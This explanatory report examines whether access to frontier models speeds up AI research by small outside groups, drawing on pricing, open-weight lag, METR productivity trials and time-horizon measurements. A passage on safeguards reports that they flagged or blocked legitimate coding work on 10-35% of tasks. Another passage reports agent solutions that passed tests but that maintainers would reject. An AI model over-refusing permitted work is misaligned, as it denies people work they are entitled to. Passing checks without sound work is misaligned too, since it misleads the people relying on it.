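# Does access to frontier models speed up AI research by small outside groups?

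## The question, and what a small group needs to do AI research

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, and most sell access through an application programming interface, or API. The customer's program sends text to the company's servers, the model produces a reply, and the customer pays by the amount of text. The company can log, limit or refuse any request. Other developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter. Academics, non-profits, start-ups and independent researchers who do AI research can get strong models either way. They use the models to write code, run experiments and produce training data, and this work may lead to better AI.

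Access to frontier models might therefore speed up AI research well outside the companies that own them, including by developers whom nobody monitors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's assessment of catastrophic risks from its own models, raises the concern that its work speeds up other developers "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It lists three channels: distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another; leaks of know-how; and a general boost to the industry through investment and chip supply. It does not list paying customers asking the model to write training code. Anthropic addressed that use four months later. The system card for its model Claude Fable 5, the document on testing and safety that accompanies a release, cites the same concern as the reason for a new safeguard against help with building frontier models.

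Anthropic does not claim to know that acceleration is bad on balance. Faster progress leaves less time for regulators and for studying models that are capable enough to be informative but too weak to be dangerous. But it may also preserve the lead of democracies over authoritarian states, and very advanced AI may arrive before computing hardware is as plentiful as it could be. These effects depend on the pace of the whole industry, and whether small groups contribute much to that pace is a separate empirical question.

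### Large labs, mid-sized developers and small outside groups

A large lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains frontier models and owns or rents very large amounts of computing power. A mid-sized developer trains its own large models with roughly a tenth of a large lab's computing power. The Chinese company DeepSeek is a plausible example, though outsiders can only estimate how many chips it has. A small outside group is one to a few dozen people working outside the large labs with at most a few hundred AI chips. Examples include a professor with some doctoral students and the non-profit EleutherAI, which began as an online chat group of volunteers and later trained open language models.

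Much of the evidence people cite about small groups is about mid-sized developers. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* interprets the new safeguard as a response to rivals, especially in China, that might use Claude to build competing models. The topics that trigger the safeguard fit this interpretation: pretraining pipelines, multi-machine training infrastructure, and AI chip design. A team with one server may pretrain a toy model, but it doesn't coordinate a cluster or design chips. Another large share of the evidence comes from inside the large labs, where staff have more computing power and often better models. Neither kind of evidence applies directly to a group of six people with one server.

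The large labs' "visibility advantage" can mean that they are easier to watch, because they are few and publish reports on their models. Outsiders check some of these reports, as the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) did with part of Anthropic's risk report. The phrase can also mean that the labs see more of what is coming, because they have models that nobody outside can use, such as the apparently stronger "Model 2" described in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

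### How developers build a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and produces a probability for every token that might come next.

In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. At each step, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic used public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, which it deduplicated and filtered. Pretraining a frontier model takes far more chips than any small group has.

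Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent. The developer first trains the model further on examples of good answers (fine-tuning). Reinforcement learning usually follows: the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Small groups do much of their work at this stage, starting from an open-weight model someone else has pretrained. A lab researcher interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) described fine-tuning as limited more by talent than by computing power. The interviews date from March 2024, and large labs have since put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, so the remark probably fits a small group's fine-tuning better than the labs' current post-training.

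Evaluation means testing the model's ability and safety. Developers repeatedly test both snapshots taken during training and the finished model, because most AI research consists of changing something in pretraining or post-training and measuring whether it helped.

### Four inputs, and which of them a model can replace

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the research process into choosing ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing code and collecting data), running them, and analysing the results. AI research draws on four inputs: skilled labour, experiment compute, data and ideas. Experiment compute is the computing power researchers use to try things out, rather than for a final training run or for serving users.

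The case for a speed-up is strongest for skilled labour. A coding agent, a model that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human input, does work that would otherwise require another engineer. The researchers whom Forethought interviewed said that coding time is typically the bottleneck in small experiments, and small experiments are nearly all that a small group can run. They also cautioned that some techniques work only at scale. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, helped make GPT-3 and GPT-4 useful but may do nothing for the much smaller GPT-2. A group could therefore run many more small experiments and still learn little about large models. These are the opinions of five people found through the interviewers' contacts, but the mechanism is plausible.

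Frontier models can also supply data, such as exercises, worked solutions and ratings of other models' answers, which a group would otherwise buy from human workers or do without. They cannot supply measurements of the physical world, which is why one interviewee singled out robotics as a field where abundant AI labour would not quickly remove the bottlenecks.

AI's contribution to research ideas is harder to judge. Chan and colleagues point to an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains much weaker at choosing goals. It describes a project on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers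 spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. A team of agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

No model replaces the compute a group needs for experiments, though models can slightly reduce the amount. An open-weight model spares the group a pretraining run it could never afford, and an API lets it use a frontier model that runs on someone else's chips. Good advice from a model can also prevent a wasted run. But training and testing a variant still takes chip-hours, whether a person or a model wrote the code.

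### What uplift means, and three claims about it

Uplift is how much more or faster a group achieves with a model than the same group would without it. Most published figures compare work done with AI to work done with no AI at all. But a group that loses access to the best model uses a slightly older model or an open-weight one instead. For decisions about access, the relevant uplift is the difference between the best model and that substitute, which the usual figures overstate.

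People also change what they work on when AI makes some tasks faster. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four code changes, an hour each. AI halves the time per code change. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work but now finishes four documents and eight code changes. Measured on the old day's tasks, which would now take six hours, uplift is 8/6, or 1.33. Measured on the new day's tasks, which would have taken twelve hours before, it is 12/8, or 1.5. The gain in value is somewhere between the two. If value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, the gain is 1.41. When AI makes code changes five times faster, the three measures become 1.67, 3 and 2.24. Asking how long the new day's work would have taken by hand gives the highest of the three.

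Discussions of speed-up often fail to distinguish three claims, each of which can be true while the next is false: that people finish tasks faster, that research results come faster, and that the small group gains on the large labs.

The evidence that AI speeds up individual tasks is fairly good. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. Both figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed cold responded, and developers in an earlier METR experiment overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know that result well, reported the smallest value gains of any subgroup.

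Research results may speed up much less than code output does. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, starts from Anthropic's statement that its engineers merge eight times as much code per day as they did before coding agents. Suppose coding took a share β of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model (Cobb-Douglas), multiplying the amount of code by M then multiplies the researcher's output by M^β, which is about 2.8 when M = 8 and β = 0.5. Research progress also depends on computing power, and on one estimate that Kwa cites it grows only as labour to the power 0.55, which reduces the gain to about 1.8. This assumes that a line of AI-written code is worth as much as a line of human code. If AI code is nearly twice as wordy, which Kwa thinks possible, the researcher's own gain falls from 2.8 to around 2. Some estimates are lower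 still. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, contrasts the fourfold gain that Anthropic staff reported with an outside estimate of 1.6.

Public contest records show the pace of progress without relying on researchers' self-assessments. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked at two long-running contests in training small models quickly, nanoGPT for language and CIFAR-10 for images. By August 2026 both included contributions from language models, and neither showed a clear change in the pace of improvement. METR found this puzzling, given how well AI systems had done on individual optimisation problems. Two contests are limited evidence, and improvements become harder to find in code that is already heavily optimised. Still, the contests are close to the kind of research a small group can do, and they give a reason not to assume that completing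 tasks faster produces research results faster.

A small group could double its pace and still fall behind the large labs if they speed up more. If a model doubles output in both, the ratio between them stays the same, so the group needs a larger uplift to catch up. A small group might gain more, since a team short of engineers has more to gain from a coding agent. But the labs' staff can use models that outsiders don't have yet (the model access gap), and the labs' computing power keeps growing. Kwa estimates that this computing power triples each year, and that the increase is worth about 1.6 times the research input even with no further help from AI.

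### An example group and its budget

A small group might have six researchers, one rented server with eight Nvidia H100 AI chips, and $10,000 a month to spend on API access. H100s are no longer the newest chips, but they are still a common unit for comparing rental prices.

The server's cost depends heavily on where the group rents it. Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, a page the rental marketplace Akash updated in November, finds most prices between $2 and $7 per chip-hour and cites a market median near $3.39. At the median, eight chips running nonstop cost about $20,000 a month. The cheapest offer in *Cheapest 8xH100 node per hour* (2026), a comparison from June, was $15.44 an hour for the whole server, or about $11,300 a month. The big cloud companies charge far more. Amazon's prepaid rate is $47.76 an hour, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared*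 (2025, updated October 2026). IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) lists Google's on-demand rate at $88.49 an hour, which would come to almost $65,000 a month.

A listed price does not guarantee that a machine is available. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes on-demand capacity as sold out in early 2026, while the price of a one-year contract rose from $1.70 per chip-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March. At the March price, the example group would pay about $13,700 a month, less than the on-demand median, but it would have to commit to paying roughly $165,000, either up front or over the year.

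Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the November 2026 API price of the company's strongest generally available model as $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output. Text that the server has already processed and stored costs $0.20 per million tokens to read again. That discount matters a great deal for agents because every step of an agent's work sends the whole conversation again, as Oz explains in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs*. In a session of 100 steps where the conversation averages 100,000 tokens, re-reading comes to 10 million tokens. If the model also writes 100,000 tokens in all, the session costs about $8 with stored text and about $84 without it. The group's $10,000 therefore buys about 1,250 such sessions a month, or about 200 per researcher, if its tools make good use of stored text, and about 120 in total if they do not. Cheaper models would allow more sessions.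 In July, Oz listed Claude Sonnet 5 at $3 and $15, and the small Haiku 4.5 at $1 and $5.

The server and API together cost about $30,000 a month at median prices, before salaries. The Decoder reported that METR allowed up to $10,000 in computing and operating costs for each agent run on the nanoGPT contest. One run at that limit would cost as much as the example group's monthly API budget.

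## Which models outsiders can use, how late and at what price

An outside group can use a strong model through a chat subscription, an API, a fine-tuning service or downloaded weights. A chat subscription suits one person asking questions, and the company usually caps the number of messages. A coding agent or an automated series of experiments needs an API because it sends thousands of requests. With either a subscription or an API, the company can change or withdraw the model.

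A group using a fine-tuning service uploads examples of the behaviour it wants. The company trains a private copy of the model on them, and the group uses that copy through the API. The group gets a model adapted to its work without renting chips to train it, but it cannot inspect the parameters. Companies have tended to offer older or smaller models in this way. They have reason to be cautious, because the service can reveal something about how they train their models and gives customers another way to weaken the safeguards.

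Open weights allow much more, because a group can retrain the model, study its internal workings and run it on a machine with no outside connection. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back. The developer also cannot monitor how people use the model or require them to install a corrected version. Although Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes its own models' weights, helped write the framework, it acknowledges that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise. A small group will usually pay a hosting company to run them. That resembles API access, except that several hosts can offer the same model, so no single company can cut everyone off.

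### Five sources of the model access gap

Staff at large labs have better access to models than outsiders do, for five reasons. Labs keep some models to themselves, release others late, add safeguards to the public versions, restrict heavy use through prices or limits, and can adapt a model to their own tasks better than outsiders can.

Before 2026, AI companies' best internal models were usually only slightly better than their public ones and came out soon afterwards. That changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and judged it too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, which it later extended to about 150 more. It chose partners for the importance of the software they maintain, a criterion that few small AI research groups meet.

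The public got a comparable model about two months after the April announcement. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 and gave a few trusted organisations Mythos 5, a version without the strict safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. On June 12 it suspended Fable 5 for all customers to comply with a US export-control order. Access returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Anthropic had no plan to release the stronger "Model 2" that Axios described.

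Developers of open models also use them before outsiders can. *Kimi K3* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reports that late in K3's development an early version of the model did most of the team's kernel optimisation (tuning low-level code for AI chips). Outsiders could use K3 from mid-July and download it from July 27. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, went on sale in late October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of the weights on November 5.

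How much a delay sets outsiders back depends on how fast the labs are advancing. The table gives illustrative figures from the AI Futures model, a quantitative forecast of AI progress. They show how many times faster software research and development would go with the AI available at each date.

| Date | Inside the lab | Outsiders three months behind | Outsiders six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
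| June 2028 (AI automates coding) | 2.8× | about 2× | about 1.5× |
| February 2029 (AI outperforms top human experts) | 84× | 9× | 3.3× |
| May 2029 (superintelligence) | 1,700× | 84× | 9× |

These are forecasts, and nobody has observed speed-ups close to the larger ones. The 2028 figures for outsiders are guesses even by the table's own standard. With a six-month delay, the lab's forecast speed-up is a little under twice the outsiders' in June 2028 and almost 190 times theirs by May 2029. The table probably overstates the gap for outsiders such as policy researchers, whose work AI speeds up less than it does software development. It fits a small machine-learning group better. The gap's forecast growth also depends on progress accelerating sharply. If the labs keep advancing at a steady pace, the same delay sets outsiders back by roughly the same amount each year.

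Safeguards widen the gap when they block legitimate work. Moonshot's comparison of K3 with its rivals contains some of the few published figures on how often safeguards intervene. On SWE Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, Anthropic's system flagged requests to Claude Fable 5 on 35% of tasks and handed them to a weaker model instead of refusing them. On Moonshot's own coding test, 10% of tasks triggered the cybersecurity guard on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot competes with both companies, but it had little reason to exaggerate these figures, since they partly excuse its rivals' scores. The rates in everyday research could be quite different. Anthropic's separate limits on help with building frontier models affect AI research more directly.

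Cost and rate limits matter even when a model is on general sale. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after K3's launch because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. The example group has to fit its agent sessions into $10,000 a month, whereas a large lab pays only the running cost of its own model and can give its researchers far more sessions.

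Elicitation means getting the best performance a model is capable of, through further training, better instructions or better surrounding software. Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro by putting much more computing power into post-training K3, and the result gives some idea of elicitation's value. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a rise from 55.95% to 61.2% on the company's test of long coding tasks. Outsiders had K3's weights for about three months before K3.1 Pro appeared, but a small group could not have afforded post-training on that scale. Once a lab releases the improved model, outsiders get most of the benefit, particularly AI researchers, whose coding and experiments resemble the tasks labs train for.

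Non-release and long delays are probably the most serious of the five for a small group. More funding can help a group pay high prices, and some safeguards have exemptions, but a group cannot buy access to an unreleased model.

### How far open-weight models trail

In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared them on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and measured how long it had been since the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It refitted the index many times on resampled benchmark scores and counted a model as not significantly better if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the refits.

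That test is lenient, and when Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. According to Epoch, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so this difference corresponds to about seven months of progress. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on April 20 and scored 151.6, while GPT-5.5 came out three days later and scored 158.2.

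Open models tend to lag further behind closed ones on tests that developers cannot prepare for. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret, and by 4 to 6 months on public ones. Epoch warns that its four-month estimate may be too low, both for this reason and because the index leaves out unreleased closed models. The estimate covers only the lag behind the best public models, and the lag behind what lab staff use is greater.

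Government testers reached similar results for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found it similar in overall capabilities to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, put it 4 to 7 months behind in cyber capabilities, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate that put the next version, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch's own cyber index.

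Moonshot's newest models may have narrowed the lag. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that K3 ranks third on the intelligence index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot concedes a noticeable gap in user experience between K3 and those two models. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

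The results are less favourable in real use. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that K3.1 Pro ranked first among open models on Agent Arena but thirteenth overall. Agent Arena scores models on what happens in users' own sessions, such as complaints, corrections and failed commands, and K3.1 Pro's rank is based on more than 17,500 sessions. The article also notes that the closed models' Terminal-Bench scores include fallback, which may have lowered those scores. About half a year seems a reasonable working estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones, with a wider gap on unfamiliar tasks.

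This lag could grow if companies stop publishing their best weights. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes the lag as roughly constant but notes that companies often change their minds about openness. Meta, once a leading advocate of open models, reportedly decided to keep its next generation closed, then reportedly planned to offer open versions eventually. Alibaba seemed to be moving towards closed releases in the spring, but in July it promised to publish the weights of a 2.4-trillion-parameter model.

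### What hardware runs an open model

A model's parameters must fit in the memory of the chips that run it. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes (TB) at the usual 16 bits each. Quantisation, which stores each parameter less precisely, reduces this to about 1.4 TB at 4 bits. The model uses only about 104 billion parameters for any one token, which reduces computation but saves little memory, because the next token may need different ones.

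The example group's eight H100 chips have 640 gigabytes (GB) of memory, less than half of what K3.1 Pro needs. The chip maker AMD ran the original K3, a download of about 1.56 TB, on eight of its newer MI355X chips, aiming for a working set-up rather than high speed. The cloud company Hyperstack ran the original K3 on 32 rented H100s for $64 an hour in total, or about $47,000 a month. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for efficient service.

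Paying for K3 through Moonshot's API makes more sense for most small groups. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens of input, $15 per million of output and $0.30 per million of stored text. The long agent session that costs about $8 with Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about $5 with K3. A group would need to run about 13 such sessions every hour, day and night, before Hyperstack's 32 chips became cheaper. The saving over Fable 5.2 is smaller than one would expect from the list prices, because agents mostly re-read stored text and Anthropic charges less for that than Moonshot.

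Smaller models run on much cheaper machines. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, could run models matching the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, its data show that EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% about seven months earlier. Epoch cautioned that developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

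Results from 2026 broadly support the estimate. In April Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, matched GPT-5 from eight months before, though only at low and medium effort, which were not GPT-5's strongest settings. The small models did well on agentic tasks but much worse on facts. They scored −42 and −45 on a test that penalises wrong answers, against −10 for GPT-5. Weak factual recall may matter less to a research group whose agent can look things up. In August the software developer Willison (2026) noted that the newer Qwen 3.8 27B scored one point below GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, on Artificial Analysis' general index. Since CAISI had put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, this again suggests a lag of about eight months, although the two comparisons used different tests.

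### Why cheaper AI may still cost more

The price of a fixed level of performance is falling quickly. Epoch's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $8 today would cost about 60 cents in a year. Some prices have fallen much faster. Answering a question on a PhD-level science test at 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that prices fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, with large differences between tasks.

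However, a group trying to keep up with the large labs wants the current best model, and the price of the best model has changed much less. Xinhua put K3's API price at a third of Fable 5's, which implies that Fable 5 cost about $45 per million output tokens in July. Fable 5.2 cost $40 in November.

Using the best model at full strength may well become more expensive. Models do better on hard problems when they reason for longer or many copies work in parallel, so a task can cost more even if the price per token stays the same. If 100 agents each run one $8 session on a problem, the attempt costs $800, and the example group can afford about 12 such attempts a month. Larger models also tend to need more chips to serve. Chips are scarce, as the rise in one-year rental prices in early 2026 showed, and a lab that can use them profitably in its own research has less reason to sell time on them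 cheaply.

### What the example group can use today

In December 2026 the group can buy access to the two public models at the top of the ECI, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Both are strong, but they are still unreliable as substitutes for staff. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that when Epoch tested them on its own work in November, neither met the standard it expects of an employee. Labs do not usually publish when their staff first used a model. If the two months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 are typical, labs have had the best capability the group can buy for at least two months, and any unreleased model makes the real gap larger.

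K3.1 Pro, through Moonshot's API or another host, is perhaps half a year behind the best public models and therefore eight months or more behind the labs. On its own eight-chip server, the group could run a model the size of GLM-5.2, which would take up about 380 GB at 4 bits, or a separate copy of a 27-billion-parameter model on each chip. But the group has no other chips for experiments, so each chip that serves a model leaves one fewer for training runs.

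If every company that sells closed models refused to serve the group, the group would therefore lose about half a year of progress in general capability, and more on tasks where open models are weak. It would keep most of the speed-up from using AI, and would pay less per session for the weaker model.

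## Coding agents and the speed of research engineering

Research engineering is the programming that turns an idea into a working experiment: preparing data, writing training code, running it and finding out why it fails. A coding agent can do much of this. It consists of a language model and a program that lets the model open files, edit them and run commands. The program sends the result of each command back to the model, which picks the next step.

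### An agent reproducing a paper's training code

Suppose a researcher in the example group wants to reproduce a published fine-tuning method before trying to improve it, but the original code is missing or no longer runs. The researcher gives the agent the paper, an open-weight model to train and a result to match, such as 62% on a benchmark.

The agent starts by reading the paper, the group's existing code and the configuration files, which hold settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters). It drafts a plan for the researcher to approve. Then it writes code to load the data, compute the training loss (the error that training reduces) and score the finished model. It runs short checks before occupying all eight chips for a day. One common check is to train on a handful of examples. If the code works, the model should soon memorise them and the loss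 should fall almost to zero. When a run crashes, the agent reads the error message, edits the code and tries again. Once the short runs work, it starts the full run, follows the log and compares the final score with the paper's.

The researcher still has to settle details that papers often omit, such as how the learning rate changes during training. The agent can guess, but testing each guess takes another training run. If the reproduction scores 58%, the difference from the paper's score could come from a bug, chance variation between runs or a trick the paper doesn't mention, and the researcher has to decide how many chip-hours to use finding out. The worst errors don't crash the program. Computing the loss on the questions as well as the answers may produce a slightly worse model, and test questions that have leaked into the training data make the score higher than it should be.

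Many researchers check for such errors only lightly. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts from a 2025 survey of researchers who write code, most of them at US universities. Over half described running the generated code, but few mentioned automated tests or review by another person. Respondents' confidence in their checking was unrelated to which checks they used. Less experienced programmers trusted the AI more than themselves, while experienced ones trusted themselves more.

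Directing an agent does not seem to require an expert. Anthropic found that sessions with its agent, Claude Code, succeed more often when the user knows the subject well, but intermediate users do nearly as well as experts. The share of sessions spent on debugging also fell by nearly half over seven months. A group of six therefore probably does not need a specialist for every tool, provided someone can recognise a wrong result.

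### METR's developer trials

The best-known experiment on AI and programming speed found that AI slowed developers down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial, run from February to June 2025, in which 16 developers worked on mature software projects where they had an average of five years' experience. The developers described 246 real tasks from these projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are much weaker than current models.

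Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by about 20%. They may have misjudged the time because waiting for a model and reading its output is less tiring than writing code. The developers knew their projects so well that a model without that knowledge had little to offer them. A researcher working from an unfamiliar paper has more to gain.

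METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it the following February. It covered 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new recruits (15% less to 9% more), though both intervals include no effect.

METR called these results an unreliable signal, mainly because more developers now refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably deterred others. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours instead of 20. Another completed none of the tasks that METR assigned to be done without AI. Developers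 who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

Most of these problems remove the people and tasks that AI helps most, so the true speed-up was probably larger than the estimates. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states more firmly that newer models cause "material acceleration", a conclusion based on METR's conversations with developers as well as the measurements.

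Developers' refusal to work without AI shows that they value it, but not how much faster it makes them. The participants in the first trial also thought AI was helping. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent recalled that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025, when the trial then under way was measuring a slowdown, though in different people. METR also examined seven respondents who reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. Two of them had public output that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains.

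### Transcripts from METR's own staff

METR is a small outside group, so records of its staff's work are unusually direct evidence. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. For each person and day, it divided the time the completed tasks would have taken without AI by the time the person spent on them. METR used OpenAI's GPT-5 to estimate the time without AI from a summary of each transcript, excluding failed and abandoned work. It measured the time with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. For example, someone who was active in twelve windows, or two hours, and completed work estimated to take ten hours without AI would have a time-savings factor of 5.

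The factors ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 across the seven people. The person with the highest factor ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one at a time. Running agents in parallel may explain some of the difference, though people may also give extra agents less important work.

METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on productivity gains, partly because people use agents for work they would otherwise skip. One staff member reviewed eight finished code changes and judged that three and a half of them, which made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI, would not have been done by hand. GPT-5's estimates, which were for an experienced engineer who does not specialise in the work, also tended to be longer than the staff's. Epoch AI also regards its estimates from engineers' output as an upper bound, because without AI the engineers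 would have built less or built it differently.

The transcripts also leave out time spent without a coding agent. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding, with a fourfold time saving, and four hours in meetings. That day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the overall time saving is a factor of 2.5. But if the researcher also split the day evenly between coding and meetings before using AI, the work from one of those earlier days would now take five hours instead of eight, a factor of 1.6.

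Several staff members in the transcript study estimated at the end of the day how much faster Claude Code had made them, and every estimate was lower than the factor METR had calculated for that person. The developer trial found the opposite. It compared self-reports with measured times, whereas the transcript study compared them with another estimate, so it would be a mistake to correct every self-report by the trial's 40 percentage points.

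The sample was small, with seven people over one month. METR could check GPT-5's estimates against only 34 human ones, and GPT-5 was typically within a factor of two or three of these. Still, METR's staff write and run code to test AI models, which is much closer to a small machine-learning group's work than maintaining an old software library is. The most reasonable reading, which METR shares, is that the speedup is above 1 but well below the measured factors.

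### Time horizons and comparisons with skilled people

Testing an agent on its own avoids the problem of finding people willing to work without AI. METR's main measure of this kind is the time horizon, which is explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times skilled professionals on software, machine-learning and security tasks, or estimates the time where it has no reliable measurement. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to how long each task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and the agent usually finishes such a task several times faster.

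The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had attempted them.

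The exact length of a horizon is less certain than the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which describes the task collection METR used from January, reports measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more; METR estimated the rest. A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), found that different ways of handling uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But if the human times were consistently too high or too low by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, and a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

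The same proportional increase in task length can be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human completion time. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This matters more for interpreting the early part of the trend than the recent part, because current horizons are far beyond 30 minutes.

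Models do less well when success depends on judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, a task close to its own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the designs useful, but that the newest models were "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

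### Why passing a test may save little time

A 27-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can finish 27 hours of a researcher's own work half the time. The professionals METR timed were new to each task. METR compares them with new hires or freelance contractors, who would need much longer than someone who already knew the project. The tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and a program to score the result. A research project builds on earlier decisions that the agent may not know about, and it often has no agreed test of success.

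Code can also pass its tests and still be unacceptable. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* looked at agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, and found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the automated tests. A researcher can be more tolerant than a maintainer, since code for a one-off experiment can be untidy as long as the answer is right, but there may be no test that shows whether it is.

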